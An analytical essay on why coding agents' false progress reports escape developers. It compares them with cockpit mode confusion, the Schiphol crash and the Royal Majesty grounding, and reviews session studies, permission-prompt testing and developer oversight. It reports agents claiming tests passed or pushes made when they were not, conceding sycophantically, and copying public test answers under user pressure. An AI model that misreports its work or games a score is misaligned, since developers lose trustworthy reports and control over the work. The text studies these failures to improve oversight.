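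These studies are also most likely to miss late discoveries. A developer who finds after a week that a feature never worked will probably open a new session and describe a bug, without mentioning the old report. Tang and colleagues read each session separately, so they would not have connected the bug to the report. They did find that after a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same project had one 52 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent after a session with none. Delayed discoveries may contribute to this difference, but so would a difficult project or a demanding developer.

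Whether a discovery comes too late depends on what the developer has done in the meantime. A five-minute delay is too long if the developer has already released the program to customers, but a month's delay may not matter if nobody has used the code. The closest measure of this is Tang and colleagues' rating of the damage from each episode. In 90.5 per cent of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. In 8.4 per cent, the agent caused damage to the code or another part of the system that was easy to undo, and in 11 episodes the damage was hard to undo.

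That suggests developers usually caught problems before they did lasting harm, but the ratings cover all kinds of episode, and only those that somebody caught. They are also rough, since the model's severity rating matched the experts' in only 64 per cent of a sample of 100.

### What follows a challenge

Settling a disputed claim usually takes several exchanges. Yang and colleagues traced what happened in 286 cases, from the delivery of the faulty report to the last work on the problem:

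| Follow-up per case | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Agent tool calls | 35.19 | 19 | 85.8 |
| Recorded minutes | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

A minority of long cases pull up the averages, so the medians describe a typical case better. The recorded minutes cover only the time when the agent was writing or its tools were running, not the time the developer spent reading, testing and thinking. Twenty-eight of the cases also had gaps in their timing records.

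In another respect, the figures overstate the extra work caused by misreports, because they include work that the agent should have done in the first place. For example, one agent pushed its merged changes to the wrong repository. When the developer objected, the agent first tried another branch name, which had no effect. Eventually it pushed the changes to the contributor's fork and confirmed that they could now merge cleanly. That last push would have been needed even if the agent's first report had been honest. An honest report would have saved the developer from having to discover the problem, and possibly saved the agent some searching.

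The agent that reported 14 pending items instead of ten is a clearer example of the work a misreport causes, because it had already created the files correctly and all the follow-up came from the wrong count. Recounting the files took one directory listing. But the wrong total had also gone into a project file, so the agent had to fix that file and submit the change in a pull request, which the developer then downloaded.

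Developers are unhappier than usual during these exchanges. Yang and colleagues used a language model to label the emotion in 849 messages from the disputed cases and 849 from other SWE-chat sessions, then reviewed the labels. Forty per cent of the messages in the disputed cases expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18 per cent in the other sessions. Without the messages in which developers first challenged the claim, the share was still 31 per cent. Some of this dissatisfaction is surely annoyance that the software did not work, which developers would also have felt if the agent had accurately reported the failure.

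Some of the dissatisfied messages helped the agent. In one session, the agent reported a fix for a program that would not build on Windows. The developer replied that the automatic checks were still failing and offered to move the session to a Windows machine, where the agent could investigate the fault directly.

### Does a concession prove a misreport?

An agent's concession that it misreported its progress is weaker evidence than a person's would be, because language models tend to agree with the user, a tendency called sycophancy. A model may withdraw a correct claim when a user challenges it.

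How much a concession proves depends on how readily the agent would have conceded if it had been right:

odds after concession = odds before × P(concedes | claim was wrong) / P(concedes | claim was right)

Suppose, as an invented example, that developers are right in four disputes out of five, and that an agent concedes 95 per cent of the time when its claim was wrong and 50 per cent of the time when it was right. A concession then raises the probability that the claim was wrong from 80 to 88 per cent. A concession from a compliant agent therefore adds little evidence beyond the developer's objection, and it adds none if the agent always concedes.

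One session in Tang and colleagues shows an agent conceding under pressure. A developer was furious that the agent's changes had destroyed user accounts and, after another attempt, wrote that the new changes would have deleted them "AGAIN". The agent replied that it had tried to change the settings "AGAIN", which would have deleted the accounts "AGAIN". The developer was probably right, since they were referring to an error message about the planned changes. But the agent's reply mostly repeats the accusation and offers no separate evidence for it.

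Developers are sometimes mistaken. Transluce found it hard to judge agents' work from users' reactions, partly because some users later retracted their complaints. An objection is much more convincing when it comes with evidence. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent explained a missing message by saying that a tool never prints it during a trial run. The developer then supplied trial-run output containing the message. This disproved the agent's claim, whether or not the agent admitted it, but didn't explain why the original message was missing.

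Yang and colleagues checked the claims against the records rather than relying on concessions alone. But the records could not settle 56 of the 395 claims that agents conceded (14 per cent), and agents may have withdrawn some of those 56 even though they were accurate.

The researchers report no case in which the agent conceded that a claim was false but the records showed it was true. Such mistaken concessions may really be rare when developers are this skilled and have just watched the program fail. But the researchers knew when they read each claim that the agent had already disowned it, which could have made them quicker to find fault. Two of them coded the claims independently and agreed well on the kind of error in each, but this does not establish that each claim contained an error. Testing that would require people to judge the same claims without seeing the later argument.

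Requiring a concession also excludes the opposite mistake, in which an agent keeps defending a false claim until the developer gives up. Such disputes could be longer and more harmful than those Yang and colleagues traced. Neither problem affects their 37 per cent figure, because they judged each report in the random sample only on what had happened before the agent delivered it.

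## Does the cockpit account explain how misreports escape notice?

The cockpit account explains fairly well why a developer carries on after a misreport, but not why the report was wrong. Two accidents in which the instruments misled the crew are closer precedents than Strasbourg, where the displays were correct. A rival explanation is that agents claim success because training and users reward them for it.

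### The three conditions in a coding session

Coding agents normally act without an immediate command, which is one of the three conditions for automation surprise. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed sessions in which the agent made a median of 59 tool calls, few of which the developer ordered individually.

For that reason, this condition can't explain why one misreport gets past a developer and another doesn't. Comparing code editors with the command line, where developers hand over larger tasks, is the nearest thing to a test. In the episodes that caused damage, Tang and colleagues found that 31 per cent of the damage at the command line was to the state of the project, for instance when an agent committed work to the wrong branch, and 8 per cent was to external systems. In editors the figures were 13 and 2 per cent. A developer looking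 at the code can't easily see such damage. But disputed misreports were less frequent per message at the command line, and the two groups used different agents for different tasks, so the comparison gives this condition only weak support.

There is even less evidence about gaps in developers' mental models. An autopilot has a fixed set of modes, so Rushby could write down a pilot's model of it and search for the point where the autopilot's behavior diverges from that model. A language model has no such set, and the same request can lead to different actions on different days. Developers also often lack knowledge about the project rather than about the agent. For example, to doubt the report about the missing database tables, the developer would have had to know that the set-up routine discarded any chunk of instructions beginning with a comment.

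Session logs contain what developers wrote, which is a poor guide to what they understood. The logs often don't show what caused a misreport either. Tang and colleagues used a language model to assign causes to the misreporting episodes, and 48 per cent of its answers were "cannot determine". A proper test of the cockpit account would resemble the survey in which researchers asked 202 pilots to explain their automation's behaviour. Developers would predict what an agent will do and what its report will leave out.

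Weak feedback has the best support, because agents did correct some of the operational errors, such as malformed commands, that produce an immediate error message. Tang and colleagues put the share at 20.21 per cent. This must refer to resolved episodes, since a fifth of all 463 or so operational errors would be more than 90 self-corrections, and the whole dataset has only about 45. Nineteen out of 94 would give exactly 20.21 per cent, and on that reading the contrast with other problems is large:

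| Type of episode | Resolved | Agent corrected itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational error | 94 | 19 | 20.2% |
| Everything else | about 1,410 | about 26 | 1.8% |

These numbers are small and come from a sample that mostly excludes errors an agent fixed before anyone objected. They also cover what the agent noticed, while the cockpit account is about the operator. A failed command also differs from a false report in that it often stops the agent from continuing. Still, the contrast fits the idea that mistakes persist mainly where nothing contradicts them.

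Feedback also has to reach whoever needs it. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, an agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of the Windows command line didn't accept. The agent changed the command only after the developer passed on the error message.

### A true display and a false report

Pilots often miss what the flight mode annunciator shows, but it is nearly always right. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30 to 40 per cent of mode changes on the annunciator, although a green box highlighted each one. The remedy is to get pilots to read and understand the display. When a coding agent's progress report is false, reading it more closely may only strengthen the developer's false belief.

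The action log is a better match for the annunciator:

| | Flight mode annunciator | Action log | Work report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Flight computers | Software around the agent | The agent |
| Accuracy | Nearly always right | Nearly always right | At least one misreport in 37% of sampled reports |
| Form | A few abbreviations | A long list of commands and results | Ordinary prose |
| Main difficulty | Noticing and interpreting a change | Finding and interpreting the relevant entry | Knowing which claims to doubt |

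The log and the annunciator both contain accurate data that is hard to use, which is what Woods and Sarter mean by low observability. The log is arguably harder to use, because an annunciator shows the present mode in one place, while a developer has to work out the present state of a project from a history of commands.

Pilots also have no equivalent of the work report. The annunciator's designers decided in advance what each label would mean, and the computers that control the aircraft also determine which labels appear. An agent writes a new account each time, choosing what to mention and how confident to sound. A pilot who distrusts the annunciator can look at the altimeter, while a developer who distrusts the report has to open the log, run the program or ask the agent for what would be another report.

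### How much of the work a report describes

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of the log a report conveys. They used 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, with 355,942 tool calls, and took the agent's last message in each session as its report. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split the reports into separate claims. Simple rules then matched claims to actions by file name or command, and the language model handled the claims that the rules could not place. Omission is the share of actions left over:

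omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to / all actions)

The average was 0.906 over 5,115 sessions, so a report referred to 9.4 per cent of the actions, or about one in eleven.

In a second test, the model saw only the report and had to list the types of action behind it, such as reading, writing or running a command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich scored each list against the log with F1, a measure that penalises both missing and invented entries. The average score was 0.202 out of 1, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

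Both results are mostly effects of length. The median report had four claims. Because the procedure matched each claim to at most one action, four claims could cover no more than 4 of 59 actions, or 6.8 per cent, even if one of them was "updated all twelve configuration files". The median report covered 5.1 per cent, which is close to that ceiling. Similarly, a list of four actions that were all correct would score

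F1 = 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) ≈ 0.13

and the median score was 0.143. A short report that was accurate in every word would have done no better. The method also compares the last message with the actions of the whole session, although the agent may have described its earlier work in earlier messages.

The figures show that reports are brief, as a developer would want, but provide little evidence of whether the reports are true. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions. This matters for observability because it means a developer can't tell from a brief report that the work behind it went badly.

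Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports describe what the agent did or what it had planned to do. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types. Then they measured how much of the report's sequence appears, in order, in each of the other two:

drift = (share of report found in plan) − (share of report found in log)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports that it did all three. All three reported steps are in the plan but only two are in the log, so the drift is one-third.

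In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median drift was zero and 39 per cent of sessions had positive drift, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But drift rose steeply with divergence, the share of the plan that the agent did not carry out in order (correlation 0.55). When agents had abandoned most of the plan, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the log.

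Part of that trend is built into the arithmetic. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan must also match the log, so drift cannot be positive. More generally,

drift ≤ divergence × (length of plan / length of report)

so the highest possible drift rises with divergence, even for a report that somebody wrote at random. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three sequences and the slope hardly changed, but that doesn't remove this ceiling. Swapping reports between sessions and repeating the calculation would show how much of the trend remains to be explained. They are also careful to say that the result shows neither intent nor inaccuracy about outcomes.

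### The validation that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked both stages in which a language model interpreted text. Plan extraction passed the check. Across 50 passages, 81 per cent of the planned steps that the model listed were in the text, and it missed no steps in 41 of the passages.

The model's verdicts on the agent's claims were unreliable. A person who had not seen the verdicts checked whether any action in the log supported each of 99 claims, and agreed with the model on 56 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. Most of the model's errors favoured the agent. It classified 37 claims as supported that the person judged unsupported, and made the opposite error on only 7.

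The model had labelled 35.3 per cent of all claims unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report this figure but draw no conclusion from it, and suggest that the true share is higher. The person rejected 63 of the 99 claims, but that isn't a usable rate either. The sample came only from claims that the rules had failed to match, so claims with no corresponding action would be over-represented.

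That probably also explains why the rejected claims look cruder than most of those in Yang and colleagues' study, where claims rarely misstated what the agent had done. In one report, the agent claimed that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files. In another, it claimed to have pushed its changes, but the log contained no push. In a third, it claimed to have opened a new pull request, but the log contained only commands for inspecting existing work.

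These cases show another reason an accurate log may not help much. To catch the false claim about tests, a developer has to notice that a command is missing from a list of dozens, many of which mention tests.

### When the instruments mislead

A crew faced a similar difficulty on 25 February 2009, when a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Schiphol Airport, killing nine people. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) reports that the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, gave a height of −8 feet during the approach and classed the reading as valid. The autothrottle used this reading and switched to a mode meant for the last moments before touchdown, which cuts thrust to idle. The autopilot had a correct reading from the right-hand altimeter,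 so it kept following the descent path and raised the nose as the aircraft slowed.

The annunciator correctly showed "RETARD", but the same word also stood for an ordinary descent mode, after which the autothrottle would have gone back to protecting the selected speed. For 70 seconds the aircraft slowed and descended, as the crew wanted.

Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), written for the Board, finds all three conditions present. The autothrottle changed mode without a command. The manuals gave pilots no way to know that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter, even when the right autopilot was flying. The display showed only an ambiguous word. Dekker adds a fourth condition, unusual circumstances and a heavy workload, because a late turn towards the runway had left the crew busy.

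He also points out that this was not a typical mode error, in which the crew gives the automation an input and it interprets that input differently than they intended. To discover the problem, the crew had to notice that something had failed to happen: the speed had not stopped falling, and the mode had not changed. They noticed when the stall warning shook the control columns at 460 feet.

The Board put more weight on monitoring. The airspeed indicator was correct throughout, and its frame changed colour and flashed when the speed reached 126 knots, 18 below the selected speed, so the Board counted the crew's failure to monitor speed and nose attitude among the causes. Dekker objected to advice that amounts to telling pilots to watch the machine more closely, because it leaves the underlying fault in place. Both views can be right, since the accident combined a false input, an ambiguous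 label and accurate readings that nobody took in until too late.

The cockpit message "RETARD" resembles the report that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result came from the old version. In each case, an accurate signal was consistent with both what people expected and what was actually happening.

The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is an even closer match. In June 1995, the ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when it ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the GPS antenna's cable had come loose about 52 minutes after departure. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and heading since the last known point, without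 correcting for wind and current.

The receiver chirped for one second and displayed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. They did not notice the change for more than 34 hours.

So far this is mode confusion, since the label was accurate but nobody read it. But the receiver also kept sending its estimated positions to the autopilot, identified as GPS data. It marked them as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not check that marking. The map on the radar screen, which the officers did look at, therefore showed the ship within 200 metres of its planned track while wind and sea carried it steadily west.

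The officers' checks could not have revealed the error. Every hour they plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver. An alarm compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's estimate, but both now came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed. A separate radio navigation system on the bridge gave the right position at the site of the grounding. The officers treated it as a backup and did not compare it with the GPS carefully enough to catch the error.

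Many misreports result from a kind of dead reckoning, in which an agent estimates the state of the project from what it has just done, such as editing a file, pushing a commit or calling a set-up routine. The estimate is usually good, but it goes wrong when something other than the agent's actions affects the result, and it stays wrong until somebody checks the project independently. Like the alarm on the Royal Majesty, a test based on the agent's own assumptions can agree with the estimate even when the estimate is wrong.

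The ship's second officer also made a false report. When the captain asked him that evening whether he had seen a particular buoy, he said he had, although he had not. He later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and that perhaps the radar had failed to pick up the buoy. The NTSB concluded that he had deliberately misinformed the captain, who was then satisfied that the voyage was going to plan. The officer had reported an inference as an observation, and the GPS position he inferred it from was itself an estimate.

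The comparison with coding agents has an important limit. The officers had good reason to trust the ship's navigation system, which had been reliable for about three and a half years before a loose cable made it wrong. Agents misreport during normal operation, and often enough that a regular user will have seen it happen. A theory of how people come to rely on nearly perfect instruments doesn't explain why developers rely on reports with such a record. They may do so because checking takes more effort than dealing with the occasional error, which would be a reasonable choice rather than one likely to end in surprise.

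### Is the agent the one confused?

On the Royal Majesty, the autopilot's stored position was wrong before any officer's belief was. The same can be true of an agent. For a developer to be well informed, the state of the project, the state the agent assumes, the report and the developer's belief all have to agree, and they can come apart at different points:

| Case | Where the mismatch arose |
|---|---|
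| Strasbourg | Between the displays and the crew's belief |
| Royal Majesty | Between the ship's position and the position in the autopilot |
| Health check of the old version | Between the running software and the agent's assumption about it |
| Invented answers to planning questions | Between the agent's own records and its report |

Mode confusion describes some agents better than it describes the developers who use them. The agent that pushed a fix to a pull request an hour after the request had merged is almost a textbook example. The merge changed what a push would do, without any action by the agent, and the agent then did what would have been correct before the merge. In a cockpit, this would be a mode error following an indirect mode change.

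The agent's view of a project consists of the results of its tool calls, so the three conditions can apply directly to the agent. The project may change without the agent changing it, the agent's assumptions about the code may be incomplete, and a command may succeed but return nothing to show that it had the wrong effect.

Tang and colleagues have separate evidence that agents misjudge the state of a project. In 11.56 per cent of episodes, the agent misread the code, the system or its technical behaviour. The most common cause, making up 41 per cent of the causes assigned, was acting before gathering enough information. In one session, a developer pasted build errors that named particular files. The agent replied that these files did not exist in the current project and blamed outdated settings at the hosting company. The developer ran the build again, and the same files produced the same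 errors.

Confusion doesn't explain every false report. The invented planning answers don't fit it at all, since the empty replies were in the agent's own records. "Confusion" also normally refers to a belief, and whether a language model has beliefs is a separate question. A practical substitute is to look at what the agent does next. If it builds on the false claim, for example by writing code that needs the missing tables, the error is in the state it assumes. If its later actions avoid relying on the claim, the error is probably only in the report.

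### Rewards for claiming success

The rival explanation starts from how developers train and use the models. Tang and colleagues suggest that current training rewards may favour correct code and responses that sound complete, because honest reporting is harder to measure. They offer this as one possible explanation for the growing share of misreports and broken instructions among developers' objections, but they had no data on how any of the models was trained. The growing share also supports it only weakly, since misreports per message probably fell.

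They also argue that following instructions and writing correct code are distinct abilities, because broken instructions and faulty code appeared in the same session only 0.71 times as often as chance would predict. Misreports, by contrast, appeared in the same session as faulty code 1.20 times as often as chance would predict. Any explanation of this overlap has to allow for the fact that an agent can falsely claim success only when something has failed.

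Rewards could explain why misreports escape notice as well as why they occur. If training rewards an agent whenever a person or another model accepts its report, misreports that are caught receive less reward than those that are missed, so training would gradually favour errors that are hard to spot. No similar process shapes a cockpit annunciator. This is still only a prediction about such training, and the session studies can't show whether it has happened.

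Pressure from users is easier to study. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 34 machine-learning tasks. In each task, the agent had to improve a program that makes predictions, such as which passengers survived the Titanic. The agent's files included a public test set with its answers, while a private test set was hidden. After each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated user told the agent its public score and demanded a better one. The agent could raise that score by improving the program. It could also raise it by copying the public answers or training on them, but this would not improve the private score.

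Agents used such shortcuts in 403 of 1,326 runs, and on every task. Twelve of the 13 models used them at least once. The more capable models did so more often. After five rounds, the correlation between a model's rank on the private tests and its rate of exploitation was 0.77. A second model judged which rounds were exploitative and agreed with the majority of human reviewers 92 per cent of the time. Its errors were mostly missed cases.

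To test the effect of pressure, Chen and colleagues varied the user's tone with four of the models on three tasks, which gave 12 runs at each level:

| Pressure | Example of the user's tone | Exploited by round 5 | Average round of first exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | "Nice improvement." | 3 of 12 | 19.67 |
| Medium | "Better, but keep going." | 7 of 12 | 8.17 |
| High | "This still is not enough!!!" | 9 of 12 | 4.08 |
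| Very high | Swearing | 5 of 12 | 12.17 |

Exploitation came sooner as pressure rose from low to high, but came later when the user swore. Each combination of model and task was run only once, so the reversal and some of the earlier trend could be chance. Private performance was best under low pressure, so more pressure did not produce better programs.

Instructions had a stronger effect. Under the default prompt, all 12 runs were exploitative. A reminder that the answers belonged to a held-out test reduced this to nine, and an explicit ban on using them reduced it to one. Confusion about the task does not easily explain this, because most agents continued even after the reminder supplied the missing information. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 reread the reminder, decided not to train on the answers, and then copied them into its submission. Its public score was a perfect 1.00, and its private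 score was 0.01.

The experiment measured how agents raised a score, not what they told the user about it. The score was accurate even when it was worthless as a sign of progress. An agent that copied the answers and openly said so would count as exploitative even though it had misreported nothing. The results show that a demand for visible success can lead agents to produce the appearance of success. Whether it also leads them to write false reports remains to be tested.

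Real sessions can't easily show how much pressure from developers contributes to misreports, because misreports also lead developers to apply pressure. A developer who has just caught a false claim is likely to write an angrier message. If the next report is also false, the anger may have contributed to it, or the task may be hard.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations partly answer different questions. Weak feedback concerns why a developer doesn't notice a false claim, while the agent's mistaken assumptions and the rewards for success concern where the claim comes from. All three could be at work in one session. They do, however, predict different things:

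| Explanation | What one would expect to observe |
|---|---|
| Weak feedback to the developer | Developers catch more false claims when the evidence is easier to see, even if the reports stay the same |
| Mistaken assumptions about the project | False claims become rare once a tool result settles the question before the agent reports, and the agent acts on those that remain |
| Rewards for claiming success | False claims persist when the contrary result is already in the agent's records, and become more common when users demand success |

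The direction of the errors would also help distinguish agents that lose track of a project from agents whose misreports result from rewards. An agent that loses track should sometimes report finished work as unfinished, or a working feature as broken. If rewards are responsible, nearly all the errors should overstate the agent's success. Overstated success made up 69 per cent of the misreports that developers challenged, but developers have little reason to challenge a report that understates progress. Counting errors in both directions would require a random sample of reports.

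Existing cases support more than one explanation. The late push to a merged pull request suggests a mistaken assumption, but the invented planning answers suggest some other cause. False successes were rare in Advani's telecom tasks, but the reason is unclear. The simulated customer's checks may have discouraged false claims or given the agent information that it lacked elsewhere.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by adapting Chen and colleagues' design. Agents would work on tasks that they sometimes fail, and the experimenters would vary both the pressure from the user and whether the agent sees a decisive test result before it writes its report. They would then measure whether the report is true. If false claims disappear when agents see the result, most misreports are dead reckoning, in which the agent estimates its progress without observing it. If false claims persist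 and increase with pressure, giving agents better information won't be enough.

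## How does a developer's monitoring differ from a flight crew's?

Two trained pilots, each with assigned duties, monitor an airliner throughout its flight. A developer usually oversees an agent alone and mostly checks its plan before the work and its results afterwards, which should delay the discovery of misreports. But a developer can usually stop the work, repeat a test or restore an earlier version, none of which a crew can do in flight.

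### How an airline crew monitors

At any moment, one pilot is the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path by hand or through the autopilot, and the other is the pilot monitoring. According to the FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), the monitoring pilot watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out any deviation from the intended path, and intervenes if necessary. The role used to be called "pilot not flying", but since 2003 the FAA has preferred a name that describes what the pilot is doing.

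The guidance is advisory, but American airline regulations also require monitoring. The FAA wants an airline's procedures to set out who performs each step, when, and how to confirm that it worked. If both pilots know what should happen next, either can notice if it doesn't happen.

Similar rules apply to the automation. *FAA's AC great advice for dealing with the Pilot-COMPUTER Interface*, a summary of the guidance by the consultancy JDA Solutions, highlights the advice to check the flight mode annunciator after every change on the autopilot panel. Many airlines also require a pilot to call out each mode change. A paper by a committee advising the FAA makes both pilots responsible for knowing the modes, but puts less weight on the callout than on understanding what a mode will do and anticipating the next one. A pilot who called out "vertical speed" at Strasbourg would have named the mode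 correctly, but would still have had to connect it with the number in the window.

Air traffic controllers also follow the flight on radar, which gives the crew an outside observer. How long a crew has to act depends on the phase of flight. A wrong setting made during cruise can have no effect for an hour or more, whereas the Strasbourg crew had 58 seconds to act.

After a flight, pilots can report their own mistakes through confidential programmes. Many airlines also analyse recorded flight data, which can reveal deviations that the crew never noticed. The FAA suggests that airlines use both sources when they write or revise procedures.

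The simulator studies of unchecked mode changes show that pilots' actual monitoring falls short of these rules. One obstacle the FAA lists is that pilots get no feedback when their monitoring lapses. A pilot who skips a check usually faces no consequences, and neither does a developer who accepts a change without reading it.

### Before the agent starts

Developers do much of their oversight before the agent starts work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all but one used agents several times a week. Some set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. Many drafted a plan with the agent and split large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately.

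Usage data also suggests that developers take plans seriously. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them, but only 3 per cent of its requests for permission to take a particular action. Plans may need changing more often, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model listed the main decisions in each session and judged who made them. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

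Planning an agent's task resembles briefing an approach, but it gives the developer weaker assurance. An autopilot flies the route the crew entered, even if that route is wrong, whereas an agent may depart from a plan that the developer wrote correctly.

### While the agent works

The studies disagree about how closely developers watch. Most of the developers in the interviews hardly watched at all. A few skimmed the agent's log, or became suspicious when a run took unusually long. By contrast, developers in *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) followed the agent live during 84 per cent of their prompts. The participants were 19 Microsoft developers trying to resolve 33 open issues in software projects they had already worked on. They used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and sent it 269 prompts.

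The difference probably comes from how the researchers collected the data. Kumar and colleagues' category covered waiting for the agent as well as following its steps, so someone who looked at the screen without paying attention would have counted. The participants were also thinking aloud in front of a researcher, had no other work to turn to, and were mostly new to such agents. The interviewed developers were regular users who gave their agents small, quick tasks. The 84 per cent is therefore probably closer to the most that developers watch than to how much they normally watch.

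A smaller study, *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026), followed the attention of four engineers at a software company in the Philippines through a single task. The engineers had an agent write a script to find an Excel workbook with a "dashboard" sheet and copy some of its columns. Three of them read the agent's plan carefully. When the agent started work, two looked away from the laptop, and a third made the remark that became the paper's title.

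Afterwards, without access to the code, none of the four could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did. But a developer can judge a small script by opening the workbook it produces, without knowing how many functions it has. The researchers also planted no error, so the study shows that attention declined, but not that this caused anyone to miss a false claim.

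Developers in *SWE-chat* mostly intervened after the agent had finished. In Claude Code sessions, they interrupted 4.5 per cent of the agent's turns and pushed back on about ten times as many afterwards. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns. The low rate of interruptions doesn't prove that developers weren't watching, because the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, which left little time to interrupt, though about one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more.

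A pilot can read the flight mode annunciator at a glance, but even an attentive developer would struggle to read everything a coding agent produces. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, an average prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Daniel Vaughan's *87% Agent, 13% Human* (2026) summarises a Microsoft study of GitHub Copilot that recorded 774.7 million tool calls in 13.5 million sessions during one week in June 2026, or about 57 per session.

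### Approving individual actions

Many coding agents can ask for permission before they run a command. These requests are the closest thing developers have to a required check, because the agent waits for an answer. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of them. Most requests are presumably harmless, so the high rate could reflect good judgement as easily as habit.

To separate the two, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 paid testers. They worked in a prepared environment, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Like the false mode labels in the 747-400 simulator, the command was a planted error that the testers were supposed to notice. Of the testers, 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

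Developers protecting their own projects might do better than testers with nothing to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for a replacement, "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

The results also show that a second observer can add little. Of the 116 commands the classifier missed, the testers refused only six, or about 5 per cent. They would have caught about 16 if their chances of noticing a command had been unrelated to the classifier's. The testers mostly caught commands that the classifier also caught. Two pilots reading the same instruments may also tend to miss the same problems.

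Developers have been giving up these individual checks. New users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users grant more autonomy, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on an earlier Anthropic study. The study, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), attributes the change partly to growing trust and partly to users adjusting the default settings to their taste.

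Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026, though users can change the default. It will probably stop more destructive commands than people do. But it checks only actions, so it would not catch a false claim that a harmless edit had worked.

A developer may also oversee several agents. In 48 per cent of the Claude Code sessions in *SWE-chat*, the main agent delegated at least one task to a second agent, called a subagent. The main agent's report may then depend on the subagent's. Anthropic also describes research agents at Nuro that work unattended overnight and have pull requests ready for review by morning. Neither example shows how many developers run separate sessions at once, which would divide their attention more directly.

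### Reviewing the result

The interviewed developers did most of their checking after the agent had finished, and Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts they used:

- treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it did
- treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming the code or the agent's summary for anything odd
- trusting the agent on subjects they didn't know well

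Comparing an agent's report with its plan is an especially risky shortcut, because when an agent has abandoned most of its plan, its report tends to resemble the plan more than its actions. The developer may find that the two agree and conclude that the work is complete.

People reviewed code more carefully when more was at stake. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration.

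The developers in Kumar and colleagues' study relied less on the agent's own account. They inspected the changed lines after 67 per cent of the responses that changed code, and the agent's explanation after 31 per cent. Code is better evidence than a description of it, but most misreports concern the effect of a change, which the changed lines may not reveal. The developer with the missing database tables could have read the agent's edit, confirmed that it called the set-up routine, and still believed that the tables existed.

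The most direct check is to run the program, and agents are taking over some of that too. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students spent 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot, used as an assistant that suggests code and answers questions, and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent that can edit files and run programs itself. The students always ran the code themselves when using Copilot, but they tended to tell OpenHands to run the code and explain what it had changed.

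The students completed 60 per cent of tasks correctly with the agent, compared with 25 per cent with the assistant. For correct solutions, their own working time fell from 25.1 minutes with the assistant to 12.5 with the agent, not counting time when the agent was working. But 55 per cent said they understood the assistant's output better, a result that fell just short of statistical significance. None of the students had used a coding agent before.

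In a survey of 21 experienced developers, *Hedwig* (2026) found that 13 worried about subtle bugs that would pass review. Even so, 11 preferred the agent to check in only at major milestones. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) found that engineers thought they spent slightly more time reviewing code than before, but less time testing it. They may not have counted quick checks of an agent's output as testing.

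### Questioning the agent

A pilot who wonders "What is it doing now?" has to work out the answer from the displays, whereas a developer can ask the agent. In Kumar and colleagues' study, developers asked the agent to explain its changes in 11 per cent of prompts and to run tests in 16 per cent.

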